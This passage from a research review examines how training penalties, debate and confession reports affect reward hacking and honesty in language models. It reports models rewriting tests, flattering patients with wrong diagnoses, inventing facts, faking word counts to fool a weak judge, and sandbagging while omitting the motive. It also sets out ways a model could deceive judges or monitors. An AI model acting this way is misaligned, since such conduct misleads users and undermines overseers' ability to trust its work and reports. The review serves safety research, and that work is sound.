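Two of Wong and colleagues' tasks bear more directly on honesty than test rewriting does. In the medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. Training with this reward made the model more willing to endorse mistaken diagnoses, even though the correct answer always earned more.

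A simple probe penalty did not reduce this flattery. Wong and colleagues then lowered the detector's cut-off to flag more answers and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. They also discarded flagged answers when using the probe and switched to a stronger model for the judge. With these changes, flattery fell by 22.4 points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

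In the third task, models wrote short biographies and were rewarded for the number of facts, the share that were true and the overall quality. They learned to add invented facts. A simple judge penalty failed to prevent this, but an improved version with a stronger judge and a lower cut-off reduced the hacking rate by 86.2 points. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack.

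These results show that penalties can reduce false statements as well as coding tricks, but not whether the model believed those statements. A model that invents a birthplace may have no belief about it, and one that endorses a diagnosis the patient suggests may have come to believe it.

Easier problems reduce hacking even without a detector. On the coding task, Wong and colleagues compared a hard training set, of which the model initially solved 20%, with an easy one, of which it initially solved 49%. Without any penalty, all the runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of those on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. This is the direction the deterrence inequality predicts.

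### Penalties written during training

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew from the start which hack to look for. Baldo and colleagues instead have a language model look for hacks during training. Their method, Dynalize, is meant for tasks such as counselling and creative writing, where a reward model scores the answers because no program can check them.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers along with their scores. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour too much, and can add one new rule against such a habit to a list. A smaller judge model then checks every answer against the list. The total reward is

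reward-model score − 0.5 × number of rules broken

A rule leaves the list when none of the sampled answers breaks it any longer.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task. They measured quality with outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories.

| Training | Counselling: best score | Counselling: final score | Stories: best score | Stories: final score |
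|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model and penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model gave higher scores to answers from models trained without penalties, as one would expect if those scores came partly from hacking. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

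The penalty weight of 0.5 had little effect in Jiang and colleagues' coding runs, but it was substantial here because the average counselling score near the end of training was only about 1 and one reply could incur several penalties. Replies from the model trained without penalties broke more than four of the rules on average, which would have lowered their scores by over 2 points.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They expanded its original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 more that favoured answers without the bad habits, then trained a new policy against it. Benchmark scores again rose and then fell, and the new policy had found mostly different habits to exploit. This is a good argument for updating penalties during training, since a list of penalties fixed in advance would have missed the new habits.

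Each condition had one run, so chance could explain some of the improvement, though penalties helped on both tasks. The same language model wrote the rules and scored the main counselling results, but another judge, Kimi-K3, found a similar advantage. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment because its data and reward model are private to Sword Health, the company where most of the researchers work. The prompts and reward model for the stories are public.

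None of this is direct evidence about honesty. Beginning with "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, and anyone who reads many replies can see the habit. A lie is harder to find by reading many replies, because the language model writing the rules would need to know the facts.

### Reducing hacking without a penalty

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, compares penalties with two alternatives. One is inoculation prompting, in which the trainer tells the model to use the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to associate cheating with the instruction. Penalties and inoculation prompting both brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. Inoculation prompting worked faster than penalties but did more damage to legitimate performance.

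The second alternative is to remove hacked solutions from the examples the model learns from before reinforcement learning. In that experiment, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training, and legitimate performance didn't drop. This supports the point about exploration, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen a cheat that the model never tries. The trainer still needs a way to recognise hacked examples, but only once, before training starts.

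Kenton and colleagues found that debate training, in which a model learns to criticise mathematics solutions as well as write them, reduced reward hacking when an AI judge supplied the reward, with no penalty for dishonesty. A good criticism can reveal an error before the judge scores the solution, so a false solution earns less. This lowers the gain from cheating in the deterrence inequality instead of raising λ.

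Unlike a fixed detector, the critic in a debate can also learn to recognise new errors as the solver changes. But debate depends on the judge being able to tell a sound criticism from a misleading one. That may be easier in mathematics, where a critic can point to a faulty step, than when only the speaker knows the facts.

### Small models, short runs and known hacks

Apart from Baldo and colleagues' experiments, the main tests used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The effect of greater size is hard to predict. Cundy and Gleave found that probes separated truthful from deceptive replies better in larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, but they also expect larger reward models to need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Their training runs with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, although all three became mostly honest when the probe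 detected more than 90% of lies.

Most of the coding tests also ran for only 120 to 400 steps, and some results changed when training continued. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, λ = 1 looked unreliable after 120 steps but worked well by step 360, while one of the λ = 10 penalties looked safe at first but later stopped the model from writing programs. Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes, but they did not extend their other runs.

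In the tests of lies and coding shortcuts, the researchers knew what the misbehaviour looked like and could label it reliably, which made detectors easier to build and failures easier to notice. Wong and colleagues, for example, trained their most effective coding probe on runs in which the model had already hacked. A developer facing an unfamiliar kind of dishonesty would have no such examples. A low rate of flags could then mean that the penalty had worked or that nobody had yet built a detector for what the model was doing.

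## Rewarding honest reports separately from task performance

If a trainer penalises every shortcut it learns about, a model that admits to one loses reward it might have kept by staying silent. Suppose honest attempts at a problem fail, and the model reports after each attempt whether it took a shortcut. A program that passes the tests earns 1, and a detector catches half of the shortcuts the model doesn't admit. The trainer subtracts λ = 1.5 for each shortcut that the model admits or the detector catches.

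The table compares a single reward with a scheme that gives the report its own score, 1 if a judge accepts it and 0 if not. The judge accepts every true report and rejects all false admissions, but it rejects only half of the false denials.

| What the model does | Single reward (average) | Separate scheme: answer | Separate scheme: report (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and admits it | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
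| Cheats and denies it | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fails honestly and reports no shortcut | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fails honestly and claims to have cheated | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the single reward, the model earns the most by cheating and denying it. Admitting a shortcut instead of denying it lowers the average reward by λ(1 − q), where q is the detection rate. That reduction is 0.75 here and would be 5 at λ = 10, so a heavier penalty discourages cheating but also increases the reward lost by admitting it. With separate scores, admitting a shortcut always earns more than denying it, but cheating still earns 1 more than an honest failure.

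### Confession training

In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a report on its own conduct after each answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls this report a confession. A system message asks for it once the answer is finished, and it has three parts:

- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
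- an analysis of whether the answer followed each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. The score applies only to the report, whereas separately normalised reward channels still combine into one advantage for the whole answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time and did not train the model on the task itself at those times.

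The same weights still produce both the answer and the report, so training the report could change how the model answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by producing the honest report with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is inactive while the model writes its main answer.

#### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from its training tasks. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This average includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it hid or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

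*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, gives more detail. The model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations. Five of the evaluations tested for hallucination, with these combined results:

| | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had not hallucinated. These rates are approximate because the four figures add up to only 95.3%. Roughly one in five confessions was false.

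OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake that the model didn't notice. This is reassuring about the model's behavior in these tests, but it is weaker evidence of how honestly a model would report if it had a reason to hide something, because a confused model and a deceptive one can write the same report.

#### What training added

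In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (January 2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model seldom accused itself falsely even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had broken a particular instruction, whereas before training it more often said that it was unsure.

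After training, the model did worse on one evaluation, which tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The model is told in the prompt that developers won't deploy a model that scores above 50%. It often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. But a developer would most want to know the motive, and a report that mentions only the wrong answers makes sandbagging look like incompetence.

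Simply asking for a separate report may achieve little. The case study *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used a prompt, without training, to have a model fill in a structured record of its conduct in the same output as its answer. As the title indicates, the record mirrored the prose.

Some evidence also suggests that training in candour carries over to new situations. Li et al. (2026, *Spilling the Beans*) fine-tuned a model to admit factual mistakes, then gave it a hidden objective and questioned it afterwards. The detection score, which accounts for both missed objectives and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original model, which lied. They used supervised examples instead of a reward, so the result supports training models to report honestly but doesn't test rewarding honesty separately from task performance.

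Confession training was still a proof of concept in these accounts. OpenAI had used relatively little computation and data, and neither OpenAI nor Barak and colleagues report using it in a released model. Barak and colleagues propose adding it to every environment OpenAI uses to train its production models. This is possible because the judge doesn't need to know the correct answer.

### Whether the truth is the easiest report to write

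The reward model that judges confessions can make mistakes, so the model being trained could learn to deceive it too. Barak and colleagues argue that confessing honestly is still the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking earns more reward on average. Even if the model could also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession would earn more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. A model that rewrote a test can point to the line it changed, and the judge only has to check that line.

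In general, if the judge accepts a true admission with probability v and a false denial with probability d, admitting pays when

v > d

Bottman and Oblomkov compare an honest attempt with a bluff in a setting in which either report earns the same reward if the judge accepts it.

#### The test with a weak judge

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. In one task, the user asked for a letter in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternated. The judge was poor at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its true length. As training went on, the judge missed more violations of the length requirement in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

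This is good evidence for the argument, because while the model was learning to fool the judge in its answers, it learned to report honestly to the same judge. But the task is well suited to confessions, because the model can state the fault in one sentence, and even a judge that counts poorly can check a sentence once the report identifies it.

#### When the judge can't find what the report leaves out

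The argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to notice and hard to explain. Suppose a model subtly tampers with a measurement, and its report earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the report omits the tampering, the judge notices 2% of the time. If the report explains it, the judge misunderstands and rejects the report 5% of the time. Omitting the tampering therefore earns 0.98 on average, while admitting it earns 0.95. The model can also make the incomplete report look more candid by confessing to something minor, such as a missed word limit.

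The trainer could subtract an extra penalty of M for each omission the judge discovers. In this example, M must exceed 1.5 for the admission to earn more reward. This is deterrence again, so it fails if the judge never notices the omission. Giving the judge more computing time than the model, or more evidence, would help by raising v and lowering d.

Confession training could also produce the spillover that Bottman and Oblomkov found, in which rewarding a verdict where it is true makes it more common where it is false. If most answers follow their instructions, training will mostly reward confessions that say some version of "I complied", which could make that claim more common for answers that didn't comply. Admissions might then need a larger advantage than v > d implies, at least early in training.

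Requiring evidence for both kinds of report would reduce this problem. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded either verdict only if it came with a valid proof, their small models stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout. But they used logic puzzles, where either verdict can be proved, and a model can rarely prove that it took no shortcuts in a long task.

#### When the model doesn't know what it did

A model that rewrote a test can report doing so because it can look back at what it wrote. When it confesses, it also has access to the internal states from its answer, including any that never appeared in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought.

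It is harder for a model to report what influenced its answer than what it did. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor either the model's confession or its chain of thought and measured how well the monitor detected properties of the model's behaviour, including whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in others the confession helped. A model may not know that a hint influenced it, and the confession format covers compliance with instructions, not influences. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer the report's questions honestly but not volunteer problems that nobody thought to ask about.

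### Rewarding reports that a task is hackable

Roger Dearnaley's forum post *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes rewarding a model for reporting a loophole in its task, an idea he describes as untested. During training, the model could use a tool to report that the tests are open to cheating. If judges accepted the report, the model would receive more than the normal reward for passing, perhaps 110% of it.

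To support its claim, the model describes the hack and submits two nearly identical wrong solutions. The one that uses the hack should pass, and the one without it should fail. Several judge models check the report, a human confirms it, and the developer then repairs the tests.

Whether a 110% reward is enough depends on how often the judges accept true and false reports. If a rejected report earned nothing, reporting would earn more on average than a hack that always passes only if the judges accepted more than 91% of true reports. If they accepted 80%, the reward would have to exceed 125%. A larger reward also increases the incentive to make false reports. On a problem that the model solves honestly 5% of the time, a false report at 110% has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt if the judges accept more than about 4.5% of false reports.

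Dearnaley proposes including some training tasks known to be secure, so that a report of a loophole there suggests the model is over-reporting. Other tasks would contain a planted loophole, to catch models that use it without reporting it. After some mistaken reports, the model would get the same task again without the option to report, and the judges would watch for the hack it had described. He accepts that rewarding models for finding hacks might make them better at hacking.

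A similar proposal from August 2026, *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment*, also lacks an experiment. The model sees its score before deciding whether to submit its answer or a bug report. A commenter suggests checking the report more objectively by giving its instructions to a weaker model and seeing whether that model's score rises sharply. This works for loopholes that anyone can repeat, such as a readable file of answers. It is less useful when a reward model overrates a certain style of writing, since it may be unclear whether that is a loophole or a matter of taste.

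The closest experiment is *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), which gave coding agents tools for reporting defective tests, along with policies against reward hacking. The agents hacked significantly less and detected more of the defects. This supports giving models a legitimate alternative to cheating on an impossible task. It doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded the reports, which would give models a reason to invent defects.

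### Combining reports with penalties

OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Penalties, including those from self-report probes, can reduce cheating, but they give a model no reason to admit cheating that the detector missed. A trainer might therefore want to use both confessions and penalties.

The obvious way to combine the two rewards is to penalise the answer whenever the model confesses, while still rewarding the confession. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a speculative blog post, proposes a version of this. The model and a verifier independently report any hacks, and a stronger verifier checks both reports. If it confirms a hack that both reported, training rewards the reports and penalises the answer. The model also estimates how likely its confession is to be upheld and how likely the first verifier is to have found the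 same hack, and training rewards accurate estimates using a Brier score. Confessions to hacks that the model expects the first verifier to miss would show the developer where that verifier is weak.

Penalising an answer because the model later confesses to a hack could favour answers that leave the model less likely to confess. For example, the model might persuade itself in its reasoning that a hard-coded answer is a legitimate optimisation. The commenter on the August proposal therefore advises either letting a confessed hack keep its undeserved reward or dropping it from training. The commenter also doubts that a model could hide a hack from its own later report, since the same weights and context produce both. ML Safety Newsletter warns more generally that using confessions to train away bad behaviour selects for dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones.

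A safer combination is to base the penalty only on a detector that never sees the confession. In the example at the start, raising λ to 3 would give a cheat an average task reward of −0.5 whether or not the model admitted it, compared with 0 for an honest failure. An admission would still earn 1 on the report and a denial 0.5, so honesty would earn more on both the task and the report. The developer could use the confessions to repair the tests or train the next detector. This would make the same hack less rewarding in later episodes without lowering the reward in the episode where the model confessed.

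The institutional design and both forum proposals are untested, so the weak-judge experiment is the closest evidence on combining the two. In that experiment, the judge scored the answer for following the instructions, and the confession was rewarded separately. The confessions became more honest, but the model kept hacking because the judge still rewarded false word counts.
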